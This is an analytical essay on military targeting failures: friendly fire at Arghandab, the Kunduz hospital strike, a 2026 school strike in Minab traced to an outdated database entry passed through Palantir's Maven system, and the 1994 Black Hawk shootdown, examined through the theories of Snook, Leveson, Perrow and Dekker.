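On 9 June 2014, American and Afghan soldiers near Arghandab in Afghanistan came under fire from insurgents, and six of them moved to higher ground without telling their commander. US Central Command's investigation, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the commander and his joint terminal attack controller (the airman who directed aircraft from the ground) mistook the six men's muzzle flashes for the enemy's. They had a B-1B bomber drop two bombs on the spot, which killed five American soldiers and one Afghan.

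Before the bombs fell, the bomber's crew had told the controller that they could not detect any infrared strobes there. Friendly troops wear these small flashing lights so that aircraft can recognise them. But the crew were using a Sniper targeting pod, which cannot detect them. The mistake is easier to understand because "infrared" covers both the strobes' light and the heat that the pod's thermal camera picks up. Night-vision goggles amplify the strobes' light, which is just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, but the camera works at much longer wavelengths.

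The crew's report of no strobes was true and the controller understood the words, so a readback would have changed nothing. But the report was worthless as evidence of who was on the ground, because the pod missed every strobe and the crew would have reported none over either friendly troops or insurgents. If the pod had picked up a friendly strobe nine times out of ten, a report of no strobes would have been ten times as likely over insurgents as over friendly troops, and the controller would have been right to give it weight. Somebody could have discovered the problem only by asking whether the crew would have seen a strobe if one had been there.

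The investigating officer, Air Force Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, wrote that the key people had "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals". He thought the deaths could have been avoided if the team had understood their system's capabilities, used standard tactics and communicated effectively. His criticism is fair about the six soldiers' unreported move but less fair about the pod, because "fundamentals" makes a gap in technical knowledge sound like carelessness. The military issued both the soldiers' strobes and the bombers' pods, so it needed to tell soldiers and bomber crews that the two don't work together.

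A shorter official notice, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014), attributed the deaths to communication breakdowns and misunderstandings between the ground forces and the bomber's crew. It omitted the pod and the failure within the ground force to report the move. The notice left decisions about discipline to a senior authority in the service members' chain of command.

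### Kunduz: the right coordinates and the wrong building

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a transport aircraft with guns along one side, fired on a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz. MSF counted 42 dead. Afghan special forces, who were trying to retake the city from the Taliban, wanted the gunship to fire on the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, and the gunship's crew had the correct coordinates for that building. Nobody had ordered an attack on a hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence of events to reporters that November. US Central Command released a redacted version of the Army-led investigation in April 2016.

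MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan authorities four days before the attack, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, the military's register of places it must not attack. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early because they believed that troops were under attack, and they left without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. During the flight the aircraft's data link failed, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages, but they still had voice radio.

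Over Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, from which the targeting system was less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the intelligence headquarters. The crew rightly saw that a field could not be the target. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the ground controller's description and settled on the hospital.

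Afghan soldiers had described the headquarters as a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly fitted that description. The crew asked for more detail, but neither the controller nor the American ground commander could see either building. The controller's answers were about the headquarters, but the crew applied them to the hospital, so each exchange gave both sides more reason to think they meant the same building. The controller also asked the crew to "soften" the target for the Afghan troops, and the crew had to discuss among themselves what he meant.

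When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but by then the crew trusted the description more. Coordinates can be wrong, as the crew had just seen, but they identify one place, whereas many walled compounds have an arched gate. If the controller had asked the crew for the coordinates of the building they were targeting, he could have compared them with his own.

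About a minute before firing, the crew did report the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base, and said they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody matched the coordinates to it. They had no video from the aircraft and thought the troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

The gunship began firing at 2:08. At about 2:20 MSF staff told an American officer by telephone that their hospital was under attack. The Americans did not understand until 2:37 that MSF's hospital and the gunship's target were the same building, and by then the crew had stopped firing.

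Central Command attributed the attack to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. The equipment failures left Bagram without video and removed one way of sending the list to the crew. But the staff at Bagram needed only the voice message and the list to make the comparison, and they had both. The message reached them just a minute before the first shot. A procedure that leaves one minute for the last check depends on somebody already having the list open at the right page, so the process failure seems to me more important than the broken data link.

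Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to removal from command. None faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they had not intended to attack a hospital.

MSF rejected that reasoning. It argued that an attack need not be intentional to be a grave breach of the law, that the penalties were too light given the deaths, and that the military should not be alone in investigating itself. It asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the required consent. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness can amount to a war crime. MSF also asked why nobody had called off the attack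 when the crew had so much reason for doubt, and there is no good explanation in the official account. Campbell himself said that the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

### Minab: what anyone can check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two was built at some point between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Bloomberg's reporters describe a commercial image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed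 an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Reports differ on how many people the strike on the Iranian school killed. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty's count of 156 people, including 120 children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

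Officials have disclosed much less. The Pentagon announced a command investigation in March and has since said only that it is continuing. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted this. President Trump told an interviewer in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Trump also conceded it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was to blame.

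The account below of why the school was on a target list comes entirely from anonymous officials and others who spoke to reporters. Several news organisations have published consistent accounts, which is somewhat reassuring, but their sources may be the same few people, who may have reasons to blame a particular office.

### A note in the wrong system

Bloomberg's first long account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), traces the information to 2019. That year, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at what American records described as a naval facility and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but none updated the database.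 The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs" in 2020. Its replacement is years late, so the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists. At Kunduz, the no-strike list was right, but nobody consulted it in time. At Minab, checking the target against the no-strike list might not have revealed a mistake, because both came from MIDB and an old label could have made both wrong.

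This record was neglected because analysts understandably put other work first. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea instead of Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). Before the war, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Because a missile launcher may move overnight and a building won't, this order makes sense for keeping locations current. But a building's use can change while its location stays the same, so checking its location would not reveal the change.

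The old classification then entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff plan attacks. Minab was among the targets recommended for the first day. It passed through the usual stages, which involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues in the reviewers' defence that people who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. To find the error, they would have needed to compare old and new satellite pictures, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that.

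### Whether anyone saw a warning

CNN's sources gave a more damaging account on 7 July, saying that the system used to develop targets carried warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could join the strike list, according to a Greek summary of the report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026). Three sources said senior commanders had gone ahead despite the warnings. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision had contributed directly to the attack on the school.

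Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

Both accounts can be true. The warnings may have concerned only the age of a record, while Maven's users expected the software to compare the record with newer evidence. The staff who used Maven may also never have seen what the senior officers saw. A better alert might have saved the school if nobody saw a warning, but officers who saw one and approved the target anyway might have overridden another alert too.

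How unreasonable it was to override the warning depends partly on how many records had it, and nobody has published that number. CNN reported that much of the intelligence for the opening attacks was more than ten years old, so the number may have been large. If 500 of 1,000 targets had a warning and one of those 500 was a school, an officer who approved all 500 would have been right 499 times, and the warning would not have helped him identify the school. The controller at Washington's airport had a similar problem with an alert that sounded the same whether the danger was remote or immediate.

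A rare error can still be worth looking for when it would kill more than a hundred children. If a quick comparison with a recent satellite picture and a public map took ten minutes, 500 comparisons would take about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours each for ten analysts. The analysts did not need a complete new record to notice a football pitch and a separate entrance. These comparisons would not have brought the database up to date, which is a much longer job. When the military refreshed several thousand North Korean targets from 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year.

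### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

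The company's reply and the officials' account can both be true. The officials said staff expected a check that Maven may never have been meant to perform, and software can work as specified while its users misunderstand it. Fogarty similarly wrote that the Aegis system on the Vincennes had "functioned as designed". Whether Palantir shares responsibility for the misunderstanding depends on facts that nobody has made public, such as what its trainers told the staff and how Maven displayed an old record. Showing the age of the data beside the target would be one obvious precaution.

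After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, at least by then, but adding it doesn't show that the earlier version was defective. Treating improvements as admissions of fault would make companies slower to improve their products. The public does not know how many anomalies the new functions miss or how many of their warnings are false.

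Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* stated that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This difference matters less for Minab because the wrong label was older than both Maven and Claude. The published accounts contain no evidence that a model decided on its own to attack a school.

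The claims about Minab therefore have quite different support:

| Claim | Who made it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A wall divided the school from the base years before the strike | Amnesty International and reporters, from satellite images | Already public |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in an unconnected tool | People familiar with the investigation, to Bloomberg | The entry itself |
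| Senior officers approved targets despite warnings about old data | Three anonymous sources, to CNN | The approval records |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Officials involved in the investigation, to Bloomberg | The investigators' interviews |
| No evidence shows that Maven was at fault | Palantir | Maven's specification and logs |

### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

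It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to consider each target, but the figure is a rate, and several teams can work at the same time. If the work divides evenly,

time for each target = interval between targets × number of teams.

A single team would have had 86 seconds per target. A hundred teams working in parallel could have spent 2 hours and 24 minutes on each target and still finished one every 86 seconds on average. The military also prepared its list before the first missile was launched. According to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If that meant five days of work around the clock, 20 teams could have spent the same 2 hours and 24 minutes on each target.

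There is less time per target at any stage that only one person can perform. If a single senior officer had to approve all 1,000 targets in those five days, working 16 hours a day on nothing else, he would have had less than five minutes for each. Nobody has reported how many officers shared the approvals, or how many targets needed approval because of a warning. The average also doesn't show how the officers divided their time. A sensible officer would spend seconds on an isolated missile site and much longer on a building in a town, provided that the record showed doubt about the building.

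The officials gave Bloomberg times for only one part of the work, preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each target fits the aims of the operation. They said this had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that much of it took several minutes with Maven. The published accounts do not show how staff had used those hours. The faster process may have removed an informal, unwritten check if they had spent the time looking at pictures and asking each other questions, but nothing of value was lost if the software only saved them from copying coordinates between programs.

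### The check that everyone left to someone else

Someone had to check that the building in Minab was still military, but the accounts suggest that each group could assume another had done so. The analyst recorded the change in 2019, and a colleague who knew about the remark could easily have assumed that someone was dealing with it. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to catch outdated data. Palantir regarded the data as the government's responsibility. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Bloomberg that commands rely on its analysts for expert support, while doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike.

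Two other groups might have checked the target again. The first was the officials who would have done "target vetting", a review of new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this step optional, but a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a war. Central Command vetted targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's summary of Bloomberg's report, it is unclear whether it used this process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the military's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

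The second was Central Command's civilian-harm team, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning, so restoring the nine posts would not have been enough. Such reviews had become routine but not mandatory, which made them easy to drop. A review might not have caught the error, but a large part of these teams' work is mapping the civilians around a target, and they would have been looking for places like a school next to a base.

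Adding reviewers helps much less if they all start from the same record. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing an outdated label. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss it only once in 32 cases. If they share one old image and one database entry, and all notice or miss the error together, they will miss it half the time. If each assumes an earlier reviewer has confirmed the label, all five may sign off without anyone having checked it.

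Staff who assumed the data were sound because Maven gave no warning made the same error as the controller at Arghandab. The absence of a warning is evidence of sound data only if the system would have warned of a problem. Automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, may partly explain the error, but the staff may also not have known which checks Maven did not perform.

In a letter to Hegseth of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a potential target, and what procedures there are for reviewing the target afterwards. An analyst's remark is useful only if somebody has a duty to read it and either correct the record or explain why not. Connecting the databases would help deliver the remark but would not give anyone that duty.

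### The unreleased report

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. That gave the investigator some independence, but in April he submitted his findings to the command that had carried out the strike, and it kept them.

Cohen reported in July that the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, because agencies that might have had a role in the error should not examine it. This reasoning has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have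 gone ahead at the same time.

The restriction on the interviews is harder to defend, because confidentiality in a safety investigation protects witnesses so that others can learn from them. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said, although commanders still attacking targets in Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

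In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reported. After Kunduz, Central Command had treated the lack of intent as an answer to that charge. The same defence would not refute the UN finding, which rests largely on what the attackers failed to check. Without the American records, outsiders can't tell whether officers ignored a warning about this building or never received one.

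In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. An Atlantic article, summarised in Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, said the findings were still unpublished in late November. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing.

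## What scholars found when they reopened a case: the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, but after this earlier American attack on the wrong target, an Air Force board gathered 25 volumes of evidence, and scholars have since argued over what it means. The pilots who fired testified, so investigators could ask them what they had been thinking. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks the shootdown as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War, and Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) discussed it again within days of the Gettysburg's mistake.

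### Eight minutes over northern Iraq

American and allied fighters patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Each day the first fighters searched the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else was meant to enter. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft flying over Turkey, were responsible for tracking and identifying every aircraft in the zone. On 14 April the Black Hawk helicopters entered before the fighters, taking allied officers and Kurdish representatives to a town deep inside the zone. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters had set out, but the F-15 pilots did not.

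The fullest review is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the military's investigations. The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, detected a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar about eight minutes before he fired. He had several ways to find out whose it was, and all of them failed.

Wickson's IFF set showed no reply in Mode 1. The operation used one Mode 1 code inside the zone and another outside it. The helicopter pilots were using the outside code, as they routinely did, because nobody had told them it was wrong. In the encrypted Mode 4, Wickson saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, for reasons nobody has explained. He attributed the brief reply to an equipment fault, but it arguably deserved more weight than the lack of a reply afterward, which hills, garbled signals or a wrong setting could have caused.

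The helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them because their radios were still on the frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that changing frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not. The fighters could switch to an ordinary mode, but their orders omitted the Black Hawk from the list of aircraft types for which they should do so.

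Wickson reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The controller for the zone first answered "clean there", meaning his screen showed nothing, and then "hits there", meaning he had a radar contact. Major Dawn Eflein writes in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that by then he may also have had a friendly IFF reply on his screen. The correct phrase for that was "paints there". The AWACS recordings show continuous friendly replies from about four to two minutes before the shootdown. Nobody on the AWACS told the fighters that the contact might be friendly.

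The AWACS crew were on their first day of work together. The controller who had spoken to the helicopters thought they were staying near the border. The pilots had told him they were bound for "Lima", but he did not know which town this meant and did not look it up. Two experienced officers were there to advise the new crew, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping.

Wickson flew past the helicopters at about 450 knots and looked at them for three or four seconds. They had extra fuel tanks mounted on their sides, where the Hind, a Russian helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures in his training had shown such tanks. He reported two Hinds and asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm.

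May answered, "Tally two." He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but Wickson took him to be confirming that they were Hinds. May was also Wickson's squadron commander, which must have made the answer harder to question. Like the thumbs-up in Alaska, the answer made sense to both men but left out the essential information, in this case whether the helicopters were Hinds. Each pilot then fired one missile.

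### What the Board left out

Major General James Andrus, president of the Accident Investigation Board, attributed the shootdown to "a chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force running the operation and ended with Wickson's misidentification of the helicopters and May's failure to say that he had not identified them. In his signed opinion, which GAO reprinted, Andrus wrote that Wickson was "acting within the specified ROE" (rules of engagement).

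Eflein doubts that the pilots obeyed the rules. The rules required a positive identification, and the Board itself found that the pilots flew past too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. If the pilots did obey the rules, she argues, the rules were too broad, because they let a pilot destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone without waiting for a hostile act. Her argument places the fault either in the pilots' conduct or in the rules their commanders gave them.

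GAO found three deficiencies in the Board's work. The Board had blamed the helicopters' code for the missing Mode 1 reply, but a later Air Force analysis showed that, with the settings Wickson described, his set should have displayed a reply on some of his attempts regardless of the code. The Board also repeated testimony that the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the air commander, had no authority over encounters with other aircraft. Better-placed witnesses had told the Board that he had this authority. Finally, the Board did not mention that the pilots' orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to him.

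The Board never learned that that requirement had come up only a week earlier. F-15 pilots chasing an Iraqi aircraft had at first ignored repeated calls from the officer in that post to break off. The director of air operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether May had attended the meeting.

Two Air Force commands divided the cases of the 14 officers under investigation. The command responsible for the AWACS crew conducted an investigation that included new testimony and a flight in an AWACS. The other command gave the pilots' case to their own wing commander, who relied on the Board's interviews and charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. A second officer recommended dropping the charges on the grounds that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May replied, relieving May of the duty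 to identify the helicopters himself.

Captain Jim Wang, the senior director on the AWACS, was the only officer to face a court-martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty. Ten others, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, re-examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He thought the written rules had been sound enough when the operation began, and asked how so many people had come to ignore them without noticing. He called his answer practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

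Drift begins when planners write rules for the most dangerous day, when every unit must coordinate closely. On ordinary days the units rarely interact and the rules slow them down, so each unit adapts the rules to its own work. New arrivals learn the adapted version as normal. This does no harm until the units have to coordinate again. Each then follows its own version while assuming the others follow the written rules.

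One example is the rule that fighters entered the zone first. The task force let the helicopters go in earlier because they made frequent supply trips to a base just inside the border, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The pilots still assumed that any aircraft already in the zone was Iraqi. Because the helicopters usually stayed near the border, the controllers also had a custom of leaving them with the en route controller instead of handing them over to the controller for the zone. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper into the zone, and the controller talking to the F-15s was not responsible for them.

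Drift explains other parts of the story less well. The helicopter crews did not know that the zone had its own Mode 1 code, so they were not adapting a rule they found inconvenient. The task force's commander testified that staying on the other radio frequency had been presented to him as a safety measure, because the radios were incompatible. That was a decision rather than drift, though nobody checked that it worked. Drift also does little to explain why two pilots mistook a dark green helicopter for a type that Iraq painted desert tan.

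Leveson and colleagues dispute one of Snook's details on similar grounds. He attributed the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. They reply that controllers did not hand helicopters over even when they sat in their usual seats. The correction strengthens Snook's theory, because a settled custom is better evidence of drift than a broken terminal.

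### A commander with the wrong feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted accident models that would "go beyond assigning blame". Her method, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat needs a target temperature, a way to switch on the heating, and a thermometer. If someone moves the thermometer to another room, the house may be cold even though every part works. In STAMP, each level of an organisation controls the level below it in a similar way, and an accident means the control was inadequate somewhere.

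An analyst first draws the levels of command, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and writes down the limit each level had to enforce. The analyst then asks why each level failed to enforce its limit. The orders may have been wrong or missing, two controllers may each have left a task to the other, or someone may have misunderstood what was happening below. Leveson later devoted a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World* to the shootdown.

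In one loop, the task force's commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, had to make sure that fighter pilots knew when friendly helicopters were in the zone. He relied on a daily order listing every flight. Helicopter missions changed at short notice, so the order listed them only as flying "as required". The F-15 pilots' cockpit summary left out even that entry because it gave them no useful information.

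Pilkington did get feedback. He often flew as a passenger in the Army's helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to be following those flights properly. He also flew F-16s, and the briefings he attended with that squadron included the helicopters' schedule, so he concluded that every squadron had it. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, so their squadron had not asked for it.

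Pilkington checked in person, but he checked the one fighter squadron that had solved the problem for itself. No routine audit compared what different squadrons received. Someone could have found the gap by asking an F-15 pilot to show which helicopters were on his summary. Pilkington had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, mainly because he worried about supervision of the F-15 unit. The Air Force command in Europe said it could not spare one, but found one after the shootdown.

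### Four theories and what would have counted against them

Two older ideas compete with drift and STAMP. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents whatever their managers do, because their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Safeguards add more parts that can interact. Researchers in a rival school study "high reliability organisations", which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. The task force had seemed to be one, with over 50,000 flying hours and no major accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that that school's lessons are of limited use in complex, high-risk systems.

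The safety researcher Sidney Dekker treats human error as a symptom of deeper problems. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), he advises investigators to assume that people did what made sense to them at the time, and to find out why it made sense.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would have counted against it in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical drift | Old local customs that differ between units and clash when the units must coordinate | Units that were following the written rules, or lapses that began that day |
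| STAMP | Missing limits, false pictures or poor feedback above the people who erred | Commanders with accurate information and enforced rules |
| Normal accidents | Unforeseen interactions, and no time to interrupt them | Plenty of time to stop and check |
| Error as a symptom | Actions that made sense given what each person knew | An action that made no sense even then |

The drift explanation was testable, and it mostly held up. The operation's plan dated from 1991, and several of the customs that departed from it were well established. But those customs had also been in place on many days without a shootdown, so they explain why the operation was dangerous better than why the helicopters were lost on 14 April.

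Perrow's theory explains the shootdown least well. The interactions were complex, and nobody had foreseen how an early helicopter flight, a missing schedule and incompatible radios would combine. But the system was not tightly coupled in the way his theory requires. The mission director told GAO that the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they could leave the zone. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security area and posed no threat to the F-15s. Pilkington attributed some of the pilots' haste to rivalry, because F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and might have taken the credit. Snook also described the shootdown as a normal accident, but the pilots largely created the shortage of time themselves.

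Dekker's principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time is hard to refute. The Board found that May had not identified the helicopters but let the attack continue. This makes sense if he trusted Wickson's judgement, which is plausible. But an investigator can nearly always find some belief that makes an action sensible, so the principle is more useful as a rule for interviews than as a claim about what caused an accident.

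STAMP is also more a method than a prediction, because any accident can be described as a failure of control. A STAMP analysis can still get facts wrong. Leveson and colleagues say the Board blamed the helicopters' code for the silence in Mode 4, but the Board was explaining the silence in Mode 1. They also say Wang was charged with negligent homicide, but the charge was dereliction of duty. These errors don't affect their main argument, but they are easy to check, unlike a finding of "inadequate control".

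A better test of such methods is whether different people using the same method reach the same answer. *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) sets this standard for Why-Because Analysis, in which analysts link two facts if one would not have occurred without the other. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004) had applied the method to this case and compared the result with Snook's. It relied on the summary of the Board's report, so it probably inherited some of the summary's omissions. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) used the shootdown to review several other methods. Because the case is so well known, it makes methods easy to compare but is a poor test of whether they can predict accidents.

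### Does explaining the system excuse the people?

Those who favour systemic explanations argue that the people closest to an accident usually act reasonably on what they know, that others decide what information they get, and that different people in their place would probably have done the same. If so, changing the conditions people work in will prevent more accidents than punishing individuals.

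The first premise is only partly true of the pilots. They had good reason to think that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. But Wickson told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and acknowledged that the helicopters could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds. So even if he had identified the type correctly, he would not have known whose they were. May said with hindsight that they should have made another pass. Both men were speaking after they knew the outcome, but another pass was an obvious precaution at the time, and they had little to lose by making one.

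The second premise is much stronger, because other people had chosen the pilots' training pictures, radios and flight information. The third is uncertain. The incident a week earlier suggests that other F-15 pilots might also have attacked without consulting anyone, but it shows that the pilots' commanders had just told the squadron not to.

What the military did next supports this conclusion well. Commanders first added helicopter flight times to the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. They could make all these changes without deciding who was guilty. The flight times alone would very probably have prevented the shootdown, because Wickson would have had a reason to think of Black Hawks. An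 Air Force task force named only two contributing failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots. Anyone who had read only that finding would have retrained both crews and might never have thought of the radios.

Finding more to fix has a drawback, however, because a count of mistakes does not show which ones mattered. One official counted over 130 separate mistakes, and teams of reviewers made hundreds of recommendations. White stripes on a helicopter help only if a fighter pilot looks carefully, but he can see its flight time on his summary before he takes off.

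One objection critics make to systemic explanation is that it dissolves responsibility. If the pilots' circumstances explain what they did, then Pilkington's circumstances, including the refusal of his request for an F-15 pilot, explain what he did, and so on upwards until nobody is answerable for anything. This doesn't follow logically, because a full explanation of why a driver was speeding doesn't make the speed safe or lawful, and a commander can be answerable for a gap that he had the power to close. But it can happen in practice, and the Board's report is an example. The Board's senior legal adviser told GAO that the report did not discuss the pilots' duty to report to the command officer because that officer already knew about the interception, so the Board did not consider their failure to report a significant cause. This may be a fair judgement about cause, but it also kept a question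 about the pilots' conduct out of the report. GAO thought that this and the other omissions could have influenced the disciplinary decisions, though not the Board's conclusion about the cause.

Blaming individuals can also let others avoid responsibility. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide, reasoning that the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". But the mistake seems foreseeable, since preventing such mistakes was a large part of the crew's job.

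The other objection is that a systemic account can explain any outcome once it is known. If Wickson had recognised the Black Hawks, the same scholars might have praised the operation's layers of protection. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons backwards from the accident. The best answer is evidence from before it. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radars onto them too often, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. The helicopter pilots got new radios only after the shootdown. If a systemic theory had predicted that compatible radios would reduce these incidents, commanders could have counted them to see whether it was wrong.

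### Just culture, and who draws the line

The usual compromise between the two sides is "just culture", which James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. An organisation with a just culture does not punish honest mistakes, so people report them, but it does punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Many versions add a middle category for people who have drifted into a risky habit, and give them coaching instead of punishment. This answers the charge that systemic explanation excuses everyone, because investigators can study the whole system while the few people who acted recklessly are dealt with separately.

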